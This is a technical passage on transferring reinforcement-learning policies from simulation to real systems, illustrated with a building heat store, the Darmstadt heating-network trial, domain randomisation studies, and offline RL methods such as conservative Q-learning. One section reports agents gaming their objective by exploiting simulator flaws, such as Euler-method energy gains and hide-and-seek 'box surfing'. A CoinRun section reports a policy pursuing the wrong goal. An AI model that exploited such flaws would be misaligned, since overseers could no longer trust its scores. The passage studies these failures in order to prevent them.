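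P gives the probabilities of the next state, and O gives the probabilities of the sensor readings, as in the first section. D measures how much two probability distributions differ. The averages are over situations that occur in the real environment. For example, if the simulated heater fails to start once in 100 attempts and the real one five times, the failure probabilities differ by four percentage points.

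In symbols, the performance gap of a policy π is

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |.

The same reality gap can produce very different performance gaps, depending on the policy. A simulator that ignores heat losses from the tank is accurate enough for a policy that never stores heat, but not for one that fills the tank every night. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore note that successful transfer doesn't require a perfect simulator. A small performance gap, which they describe as the aim of transfer, isn't enough on its own, because a policy that never turns the heater on performs equally badly in both environments.

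### Where simulators go wrong

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sort simulator errors by the part of the decision process they affect: observations, actions, transitions or rewards. Aljalbout and colleagues give a longer list of physical causes and typical symptoms. Applied to the heat store, the main sources might look like this:

| Source of error | Simulator | Real building | Possible symptom |
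|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Water has one temperature throughout the tank | Hot water collects at the top | Less usable heat than predicted |
| Parameters | Insulation performs as advertised | Insulation has gaps | Tank is colder every morning than predicted |
| Sensing | Policy reads the exact charge | Three thermometers give a rough idea | Policy stops charging too early or too late |
| Actuation | Heater accepts any power level | Heater has three settings | Power jumps between settings |
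| Delay | Heat arrives at once | Pump and pipes take several minutes | Temperature overshoots |
| Wear | Equipment stays new | Limescale builds up on the heater | Results get worse over months |
| Human behaviour | Tenants follow a fixed routine | Tenants react to cold rooms and open windows | Policy relies on demand that does not occur |

Delays matter most when they are long compared with the time between decisions. Suppose the policy acts every three minutes and heat takes six minutes to reach the thermometer. A policy trained without this delay will register no change after its first action, so it will add more heat before the first heat arrives.

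Some simulator errors are hard to remove even with a large budget. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that manufacturers often don't disclose how a component's built-in controller works, so engineers have to guess. Plants also change as equipment ages or owners add components, and each change may require a new simulator and another round of training. Adding detail can also slow the simulator down, because equations that combine slow temperature changes with sudden switching can take a long time to solve, which leaves time for fewer training runs.

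### Calibration and its limits

Calibration means adjusting the simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements from the plant. For the heat store, engineers could feed last month's heater settings, demand and weather into the simulator and compare its tank temperatures with the recorded ones. They would then change the insulation value and other parameters to reduce the difference, and check the result on days they hadn't used for fitting.

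A simulator can fit the measurements well and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose the timer uses 20 kWh of electricity a day and delivers 18 kWh of heat. One simulator has a perfectly efficient heater and a tank that loses 2 kWh, while another has a 90% efficient heater and a tank that loses nothing. Both match the measurements exactly. If a new policy stores the heat for twice as long, any loss from the tank doubles. The first simulator then predicts that the policy will need 22 kWh to deliver the same heat, and the second predicts 20 kWh.

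To settle the question, the engineers need a different experiment, such as leaving a full tank untouched overnight and measuring how far it cools, because more data from the same timer wouldn't help. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the same difficulty in robotics, where data from a policy that doesn't move the system enough can lead to bad updates of the simulator's parameters. Its method therefore adjusts the simulator using only the returns that policies earn on the real system.

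The problem is general, because calibration data usually come from the old controller and training produces a new one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with two terms. Better calibration on old logs reduces the first term, which depends on how badly the model fits the recorded data, but not the second, which depends on how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data.

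It is better to test the simulator over whole days, without correcting its state along the way, than one step at a time. An error of 0.1°C in the simulated tank's temperature looks negligible after one three-minute step, but if the tank gains the same error at every step, it will be 2°C too warm after an hour. It is also better to compare the quantities in the reward hour by hour than as daily totals, because too much heat in the morning may cancel too little in the evening.

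### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which the first section mentioned, gives a limit on how far errors in the transition probabilities can distort a policy's value. If the rewards are correct,

| V_sim − V_real | ≤ γ × R_max × ε / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward. The transition error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each next state, for the state and action where this sum is largest. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an R_max of 1, the limit is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 times ε.

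The factor of 90 is the product of two bounds. No state can be worth more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so wrong probabilities can change the expected value of the next state by at most 10ε, or 9ε after discounting. The same error can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum is at most ten times the one-step error, or 90ε.

Rawat tests the lemma on a bus engine that has either low or high mileage. Each period, a manager decides whether to keep it or replace it:

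| Mileage | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1 | High mileage with probability 0.5 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | High mileage |
| Either | Replace | −0.5 | Low mileage |

The best policy replaces the engine at high mileage. Under this policy, the low-mileage state has a value of 5.34 and the high-mileage state has a value of 4.31. Rawat built 200 simulators, each time estimating the transition probabilities from 25 samples of each action in each state. The average transition error was 0.156, which corresponds to estimating the transition probability of 0.5 as 0.578 or 0.422. For an error of this size, the lemma gives an upper bound of 14.0 on the value error, while the actual value error averaged 0.50.

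A limit of 14.0 rules out almost nothing, because discounted rewards between −0.5 and 1 add up to between −5 and 10, so no error could exceed 15. The actual error is small because the values of the two states differ by only 1.03. A probability that is wrong by 0.078 therefore changes the value by about 0.9 × 0.078 × 1.03 ≈ 0.072 each time the manager keeps a low-mileage engine. With later occasions discounted, this happens the equivalent of about 6.9 times, so the total error is about 6.9 × 0.072 ≈ 0.50.

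Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the usual limit is so loose. Its proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They keep track of the share that is still correct. For correct rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

| V_sim − V_real | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

The engine's rewards span 1.5 instead of 1, so the limit must be multiplied by 1.5, giving about 6.2. No formula based on the same information can give a tighter limit, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches theirs. In that case, a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the simulated machine has a small chance at each step of breaking down permanently. The engine is a much milder case because the manager can always replace a broken engine.

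Such a limit is of little use for predicting the error in a particular plant, but its form helps engineers decide where to put their effort. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the multiplier on transition errors from 90 to 9,900, but the multiplier on reward errors, 1/(1 − γ), rises only from 10 to 100. Accurate dynamics are therefore especially important when the policy has to look far ahead. The limit also falls in proportion to the transition error. In Rawat's experiment, using 200 times as many samples reduced both the transition error and the actual value error to about a fourteenth.

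Lobel and Parr also show that, in reality, the simulator's best policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the largest value error. The shortfall can be much smaller. All 1,600 simulators that Rawat fitted, with sample sizes from 25 to 5,000, led to the correct replacement policy, even though most gave an inaccurate value for it.

Another version, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), replaces the largest transition error with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Engineers can therefore run the trained policy in the simulator, list the situations it visits most, and measure how the real plant behaves in them. They have to repeat this check after further training, since the changed policy may visit different situations.

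### Why training seeks out errors

As the first section showed, a policy chosen for its high score tends to be worse than the score suggests, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. If the simulator scores equally good policies with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by an average of about 1.5 with 10 policies, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

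In this example the operator is disappointed but loses nothing, because every policy was equally good. The operator would lose money if the simulator were less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose 100 cautious policies would each save €80, and the simulator's errors for them have a standard deviation of €1. The best of them will score about €82.50. An aggressive policy would really save only €60, but it relies on conditions missing from the logs, so its error has a standard deviation of €30. It has a 23% chance of scoring higher than the best cautious policy. With twenty such aggressive policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99%.

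Training moves step by step towards policies that score well, rather than comparing a list of finished ones. Neighbouring policies share many errors, so the effective number of candidates is hard to count.

One remedy is to score the chosen policy again in a second simulator whose errors are independent of the first's. The second score is then unbiased, because its errors did not affect the choice. But two simulators built on the same data and assumptions will share many errors. Muratore and colleagues show that the expected overestimate shrinks as training averages over more variants of a simulator, which is one argument for *domain randomisation*, or training across many simulators with varied parameters. This helps with uncertain parameters, but not with effects that every variant leaves out.

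### Policies that exploited faulty physics

Some of the oldest examples come from evolutionary algorithms, which also keep whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of such cases, describes Karl Sims's attempt to evolve swimming creatures in a simulator. The simulator used the Euler method, which advances the physics in small steps and treats speeds as constant within each one. This worked well for typical motion, but creatures evolved that exploited the method's errors.

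The Euler method can create energy in a simulation. For a spring that oscillates at angular frequency ω, each time step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)². When ωh is 0.01, the spring gains about 1% over 100 steps, which may go unnoticed. At ten times that frequency, it gains about 170% over the same number of steps. Rewarding a policy for speed can therefore train it to twitch, because faster movements gain more of this false energy.

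In another case from the collection, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells to save computing time. This made the physics less accurate for small creatures, and evolution exposed situations that the simulator handled badly.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. The hiders built a shelter from boxes and locked the ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them to get in. A seeker then dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" on it to the shelter. This worked because the environment let agents move a box they were holding even while standing on it.

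*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from various areas of machine learning and concludes that such behaviour is common. But researchers remember and report the striking cases, so a collection like this can't show how often it happens.

### Checking a simulator against a real robot

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of one such exploit on a real robot. The task was to drive to a given point in a room with obstacles. The simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, while the real robot stopped. Policies learned to use the sliding to cut corners, and some of their routes were shorter than should have been possible.

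Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory in 3D, rebuilt it in the simulator, and tested nine navigation models in both places. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real results. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated results predict real ones perfectly, up to a change of scale, and 0 would mean that they are no help. The correlation for the share of successful trips was 0.18, and it rose to 0.844 after a few simple changes to the simulator's settings. On a second measure, which also counts the length of the route, the changes reduced the number of model pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order from nine to five out of 36. The researchers picked the settings that gave high correlations on these nine models, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

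*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even larger change. Across four tasks with real robots, the correlation rose from −0.475 for a standard set of simulated tests to 0.895 for simulations designed to match the real experiments.

Kadian and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a simulator mainly by such predictions, and less by how realistic it looks. An operator could try this on the heat store by running several timer settings in both the simulator and the building. Testing only four settings would prove little, since a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 24. Even a good result would apply only to timers, and a trained policy may behave in ways that no timer does.

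Impossible scores are an easier warning sign to check for. The heat that leaves the tank can't exceed the heat that went in plus whatever was there at the start. If a policy costs less than the cheapest schedule that obeys this rule, the engineers should look for an error in the simulator before trusting the result.

### The Darmstadt heating network

Lademann and colleagues describe a trial at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, one of the few to report results for the same kind of controller in simulation and on an industrial energy system. The heating network has a gas boiler, two combined heat and power units (which burn gas to make both heat and electricity), and a heat store that the controller can charge or drain. A separate buffer tank sits between the heat producers and the consumers.

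Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three options for each of the four controllable components, which gave 81 possible combinations. A built-in rule kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours after it started. The reward combined operating costs with penalties for wrong temperatures, frequent starts and short runs. The engineers trained the policy with PPO on simulated seven-day periods. A conventional rule-based controller was the baseline and also took over whenever the buffer tank's temperature left the permitted range.

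The engineers calibrated the simulator with data from the plant. In a two-day check, its totals were off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several parameters ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, which suggests that the model was still missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

| Measure | Rules, simulation (90 days) | Learned policy, simulation (90 days) | Rules, plant (3 days) | Learned policy, plant (3 days) |
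|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In the simulator, the learned policy cost 18% less than the rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. In the plant, it cost about 4% more, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. It still emitted slightly less CO₂.

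The policy behaved similarly in both settings. It kept the heat store in constant use, switching frequently between charging and draining, and never ran the second heat and power unit. This helped steady the network but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected reasons: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may not have encouraged long-term savings enough, and the discount factor gave too little weight to later rewards.

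These reasons explain why the policy missed savings in both settings, but not why it beat the rules in one and lost to them in the other. To explain that difference, Lademann and colleagues point to the simulator, whose results did not fully carry over despite the calibration. The 5% and 6% errors don't help much in finding the cause, because they concern energy totals and the clearest failure was in temperature. The heat store is a plausible source of the problem because its water forms layers of different temperatures, three sensors can't determine its charge accurately, and the policy used it all the time. The constant switching could also mean that the policy was exploiting an error in the simulated store, though nobody has shown this.

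Three days are too few to settle which controller is cheaper. The demand for heat and the factory's operating mode were the same for both controllers, but the tanks started at different temperatures. A controller that starts with a warm tank needs to supply less heat, and over three days this could affect a cost difference as small as 0.3 cents. Three days also can't include both a full working week and a weekend, the pattern that the engineers had chosen seven-day training periods to cover. The temperature result is more convincing because the difference is so large, but it still comes from one short run. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) gave each of its two controllers a month in an occupied house. A longer trial reduces the influence of the starting temperature, but in a house it also exposes each controller to different weather.

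The figures don't measure the performance gap either, because the 90 simulated days and the three real days were different tests. To measure it, the engineers could rerun both controllers in the simulator with the starting temperatures and conditions of the real runs. If the simulator reproduced the rules' results but not the learned policy's, the error would probably lie in situations that only the learned policy creates. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains data for running the simulations and results from the simulated and real experiments, so outsiders should be able to run this check too.

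## Training a policy that still works outside the simulator

Even with a calibrated simulator, the Darmstadt policy beat the conventional rules in simulation but did worse than them in the plant. Better measurements can reduce a simulator's errors but rarely remove them all, so engineers also use training methods that tolerate them. Some of these methods train the policy in many different simulators, and others use data from the real system.

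### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the training program draws new values for the simulator's uncertain parameters, usually before each episode. For the heat store, these might be the tank's heat losses, the pump's delay and the error of each thermometer. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

max over π of E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from p.

Here ξ is one set of parameter values, p is the distribution it comes from, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those values. The real building's parameters should lie within or near the sampled range, but they don't have to match any single draw. The method needs little or no real data and adds no computation once the policy is deployed, so it is a good first choice when simulation takes little compute.

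Choosing the ranges is the difficult part. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. They told the robot to walk forward at 0.8 metres per second and measured the error in its speed.

| Parameter | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
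| Floor friction (multiple of the default) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Mass of body parts (multiple of the default) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Resulting error in forward speed (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The test took place in a second simulator set to the best estimates of the robot's parameters. The narrow policy still did worst, probably because the two simulators differ in more than their parameters. The wide policy did worse than the middle one because it had learned to move cautiously. The width of the ranges made little difference to sideways walking and turning.

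A policy trained on a wide range of simulated conditions can become overly cautious because its actions have to work in all of them. Suppose the water in a tank must not exceed 90°C and the reward heavily penalises overheating. If the simulated thermometers are wrong by at most 1°C, the policy can heat the water to a reading of 89°C. If they can be wrong by 10°C, it has to stop at a reading of 80°C, even in a building with an accurate thermometer.

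*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations, such as thick insulation with large heat losses in the heat store. Starting with wide ranges can make training unstable, as Da and colleagues note, so some programs begin with a single simulator and widen the ranges as the policy improves. In *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), which trained robot hands to grasp objects, the friction coefficient was fixed at 1 at first and later varied between 0.3 and 1.2.

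*AffordSim* (2026) tested how the range of positions used in training affected a real robot's success at putting a banana on a plate. In the tests, the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in 10% of trials after training with a fixed position, and in 30%, 40%, 50% and 40% after training with windows of 10, 15, 20 and 30 cm. Training on a somewhat wider range than expected in use seems to have helped, but each setting had only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% is one more failure. The wider windows also came with more training examples. These models learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward.

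### Evidence from real machines

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes the classic experiment, in which a policy trained in simulation had to make a robot hand turn an object to one target orientation after another. On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row when trained with every kind of randomisation, and 0 when trained with none. Leaving out only the randomised physical parameters reduced the median to 2, as did leaving out only the random effects that stood in for things missing from the simulator. The benefit of noise in the observations was less clear. Most of the training time went into learning to cope with varied physics.

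The other famous early success, published in 2023, is a racing drone that beat human champions. Aljalbout and colleagues cite it as an example of both domain randomisation and careful calibration, so its wins don't show how much randomisation contributed.

Two recent vehicle experiments show why engineers shouldn't choose how much randomisation to use in training by how well the policy performs in simulation. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a car had to drift around a figure of eight. Leaving random disturbances out of training raised its success rate in simulation from 75% to 80%, but only the policy trained with full randomisation worked on the real car. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomisation survived about equally often in simulation, although the policy trained without it was tested without random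 variation, which made the test easier. The real bicycle shook violently and fell at once when controlled by policies trained without randomisation.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these real-world comparisons, with more than 10,000 trials in total. It tested a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. The model first learned from 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The table shows its average success on the real robot.

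| What varied in the simulated demonstrations | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying geometry helped more than varying appearance. Changing the camera position at every frame, instead of once per episode, raised the success rate from 20.8% to 26.7%. But geometry may not matter more than appearance for other robots or for a plant without cameras.

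Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in simulation to a modified version of the model. Real-world success rose from 5.6% to 33.4% without randomisation and to 42.8% with it, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. A large gap between simulation and reality remained, as the final policy succeeded in 70.8% of simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions. On the hardest task, hitting a block with a hammer, it succeeded in only 16.2% of real-world tests.

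Randomisation can also lower the success rate if conditions never change. *ARSTAG* (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up a screw, also by imitation. With a fixed background, the success rate was 87.5% without background randomisation and 72.5% with it. With a varying background, the rate was 0% without randomisation and 77.5% with it. An operator who can keep conditions fixed may get better results by doing so than by training for variation.

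### Average-case and worst-case training

Domain randomisation accepts a bad result in one simulator if good results elsewhere make up for it. Worst-case training maximises the return in the least favourable simulator from a set U:

max over π of min over ξ in U of J_ξ(π).

The two objectives can lead to different policies. Suppose engineers don't know how well the heat store's tank holds heat. In simulator A, 90% of the heat is left when the electricity price rises from 10 to 30 cents per kWh. In simulator B, only 20% is left. Storing 10 kWh at the lower price costs €1. The remaining heat later replaces 9 kWh of electricity worth €2.70 in A, but only 2 kWh worth €0.60 in B.

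| Policy | Saving in A | Saving in B | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank | €1.70 | −€0.40 | €0.65 | −€0.40 |
| Leave it empty | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

If the tank is as likely to leak as not, a policy trained for average performance fills it, while one trained for the worst case leaves it empty. The second policy would still leave it empty if only one tank in a thousand leaked, because the worst-case objective ignores probabilities.

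Worst-case training is suitable when a single failure is unacceptable and the engineers consider every simulator in the set plausible, because one implausible simulator can determine the whole policy. In practice, the program can train the policy more on the simulators where it currently does worst. Aljalbout and colleagues describe another approach, which trains a second agent to apply disturbances that destabilise the first.

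A less timid alternative minimises the worst *regret*, meaning the shortfall from the best policy for each simulator:

min over π of max over ξ in U of [ best return in ξ − J_ξ(π) ].

Filling the tank has a regret of €0 in A and €0.40 in B, while leaving it empty has a regret of €1.70 in A and €0 in B. Under this objective, the policy therefore fills the tank, or fills it to 81% if partial filling is possible, which makes the regret about €0.32 in both simulators. However, training with this objective requires knowing the best possible return in every simulator, which is often as hard to find as the policy itself.

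### Policies that infer the current dynamics

A policy that can distinguish A from B can act differently in each. It could fill the tank on the first day, measure how much heat is left, and continue only if the tank held its heat. Over 100 days it would save €170 in A and lose 40 cents in B, an average saving of €84.80, compared with €65 from filling the tank every day.

A policy needs memory to infer quantities that its sensors don't measure directly. The robot trained by Cha and colleagues has a recurrent network that compresses its recent history into 24 numbers. During training, a second network has to reconstruct quantities available only in simulation, such as the robot's true speed and the forces on it, from these numbers, so the compressed history must retain information about them. On the real robot, the policy receives only sensor readings and the compressed history. Rapid motor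 adaptation, an earlier method for legged robots, similarly learns to infer a compact description of the dynamics using information available only in simulation.

Estimating the dynamics from a system's history is useful when they differ between machines or change slowly, as with a fleet of tanks that age at different rates. It fails when the history doesn't contain enough information about the dynamics. For example, a policy that never fills the tank can't learn how fast the tank loses heat. The estimate may also come too late if conditions change quickly, and it may be wrong if the real system is unlike anything in training.

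### Effects nobody thought to vary

Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. If the simulated tank has one temperature throughout, varying the insulation or pump delay will not produce layers of hot and cold water.

Cha and colleagues describe the same limit for robots. Changing a robot's simulated mass or friction has the same effect as adding torque at its joints. But the simulator's equations limit which patterns of torque are possible, and these may not include the effects of soft ground or springy joints. They therefore add torques from a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. Instead of training this network, they give it new random weights every episode, so that the policy has to withstand a wide variety of errors.

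One simulated test added joint springs that were absent in training and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation averaged 0.00 metres per second, while those trained with random torques averaged 0.36, less than half the commanded speed. On the real robot, both kinds of policy walked well across a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, with extra batteries and modified feet, all the policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell, while all those trained with random torques stayed up. The evidence comes from one robot and about three training runs per method.

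Random torques cover more kinds of error than a list of parameters, but they would not simulate a failed camera, for instance. Engineers should therefore also test policies on conditions they deliberately left out of training.

### Using data from the real system

Real data can reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate. One option is to learn a correction to the simulator:

next state = simulator's prediction + g(state, action).

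Engineers run the real system, replay the same actions in the simulator, and train a network to predict the difference between the two results. If a simulated tank is at 60°C and the real one is at 58.5°C, the correction for that situation is −1.5°C. The policy then continues training in the corrected simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, so that adjusting its parameters isn't enough. In one example they cite, a network added missing aerodynamic forces to a model of a fast drone. The correction is reliable only near the recorded situations, and collecting the data may require a policy that already works fairly well.

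Real failures can also show where more simulated practice is needed. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generated training data to address a robot's past failures. Its method averaged a success rate of 86% over 300 trials, compared with 48% over the same number of trials for a version that randomised objects and surroundings. The method can only fix failures that have already happened, so the first ones must be tolerable.

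*Co-training* mixes simulated and real data in the same training run, so that the policy learns from varied conditions as well as from the real system's behaviour. If 1,000 real steps are mixed with a million simulated ones, they make up only 0.1% of the data and may have little effect on the policy. But if engineers give them much more weight, the policy may fit the peculiarities of the few days when they were collected. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe a method that penalises simulated steps whose dynamics differ strongly from the real ones.

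*Fine-tuning* trains the policy in simulation first and then continues on the real system. It is useful when the simulated policy is already safe but not good enough, and when real steps use few resources. Real steps are slower than simulated ones, so the policy has to improve with far fewer of them. A policy fine-tuned only in winter may get worse in summer. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some simulated summer days in the training data and penalising large changes from the original policy.

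### Learned world models as simulators

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict the next observation and usually the reward. Engineers can train a policy on these predictions, as they would in a hand-written simulator. This suits systems that are hard to describe with equations but have plenty of varied recordings. For the heat store, a world model could learn how tenants respond to a cold morning without anyone writing rules for their behaviour.

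World models can fail badly in situations missing from their training data, and a policy trained in them may learn to exploit those errors. Engineers can reduce this problem by repeatedly running the new policy briefly, adding the results to the data and retraining the model. Aljalbout and colleagues report that models focused on high-return situations led to better control than models with uniform accuracy.

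World models can also speed up training within an ordinary simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a system for fast, camera-guided drone racing whose world model used exact information from the simulator during training. Because the system still used a simulator, the drone's success is only indirect evidence that policies trained entirely on recorded data can work.

### Goal misgeneralisation and CoinRun

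These methods mainly help a policy remain competent when conditions change, but a policy can remain competent and still pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

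When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured getting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which suggests that it was following a direction rather than looking for the wall where the coin used to be. The network that estimated the value of each situation gave the highest value to being next to the wall, so the policy and the value network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

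An agent that only runs right still picks up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters, so a success rate of nearly 60% may not indicate partial understanding.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

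Some tasks need more variation in training than others. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With ordinary domain randomisation, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In a similar task with cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough.

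Rare examples may not be enough because training maximises the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce this policy. Minimising the worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible return in any maze, rules this policy out because the loss in the rare mazes is not scaled down by their rarity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for idealised training, assuming that the reward is correct in those mazes too.

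Practical methods estimate the regret in each maze and train more often on the mazes where it is high. The most advanced version worked at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001% of mazes, but it used exact regrets, which are rarely available. With estimated regrets, the same method did worse than ordinary randomisation on a harder task with keys and chests. A method that only replays existing mazes can't help if the cheese is in the usual place in all of them. For the heat store, somebody still has to include days when electricity is cheap at noon, or provide a generator that can create them.

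Retraining a policy for a new situation may not fully erase its old goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. When tested with unfamiliar pairs of objects, the agents still tended to favour features of their first target, even when that target was not part of the second stage. They also generally followed shape more than colour. If a heat-store policy first learned to charge at night and was later retrained on cheap midday power, engineers should therefore test it on tariffs that match neither stage.

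## Learning from logs and live operation without a simulator

The methods in the previous section mostly depend on a simulator, but for some plants and markets no simulator is accurate enough. Engineers then have to train on logs, in live operation, or both. Training on logs alone is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Its main weakness is that the logs only record what happened under the logging policy, the one in control when the data was collected.

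### Why logs lead to overvalued actions

Suppose the previous timer filled the heat store to 40% on some nights and to 70% on others, but never to 100%. Q-learning's updates depend on the best next action, so it has to compare all three levels, and with no data for 100% its estimate there is a guess. If the guess is too high, the algorithm treats 100% as the best next action and passes the error back to earlier decisions. If the guess is too low, the algorithm picks another level and the error has little effect. The values therefore drift upwards even if the guesses are right on average.

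An agent that learns live would fill the tank, save less than it predicted and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training lacks this correction. They add that training uses value estimates for unrecorded actions only in recorded situations, but the deployed policy may also encounter unrecorded situations.

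Rawat measured how much overvaluation reduces returns in a simulated shop that had 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock. Trained on 500 recorded selling seasons, a method with no protection against overvaluation earned 24.7% of the best possible return, while three methods with protection earned about 92%. A network that imitated the recorded prices earned 96.8%, because those prices were already close to the best ones. Imitation takes little effort, so engineers should try it before more elaborate methods.

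### Two forms of pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that have little support in the data. One way to do this is to train several networks on the same logs, each with different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. The policy then picks the action with the highest

score = average prediction − k × standard deviation of the predictions,

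where k sets the degree of pessimism. For the heat store, with k = 1, the numbers might be:

| Fill the tank to | Nights in the logs | Average predicted saving | Standard deviation | Average − deviation | Average + deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 | €1.00 | €0.05 | €0.95 | €1.05 |
| 70% | 180 | €1.60 | €0.10 | €1.50 | €1.70 |
| 100% | 0 | €2.30 | €1.20 | €1.10 | €3.50 |

The penalty makes the policy fill the tank to 70% instead of completely. If k were below about 0.64, the policy would still fill the tank completely. The last column adds the deviation instead of subtracting it, which is useful for choosing experiments because it favours actions that might turn out to be very good.

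Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, needs only one network. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

loss = α × [average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, logged action)] + ½ × average of [Q(s, logged action) − target]².

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so reducing it mainly lowers the highest values. The term after the minus sign raises the values of logged actions. The net downward push on each action's value is proportional to the action's share of the total of exp Q minus its share of the logs. With the average predictions in the table as Q, the three levels have 15%, 28% and 57% of the total, and 50%, 50% and 0% of the logs. The penalty therefore lowers the full tank's value and raises the other two, with relative strengths of 57, 35 and 22.

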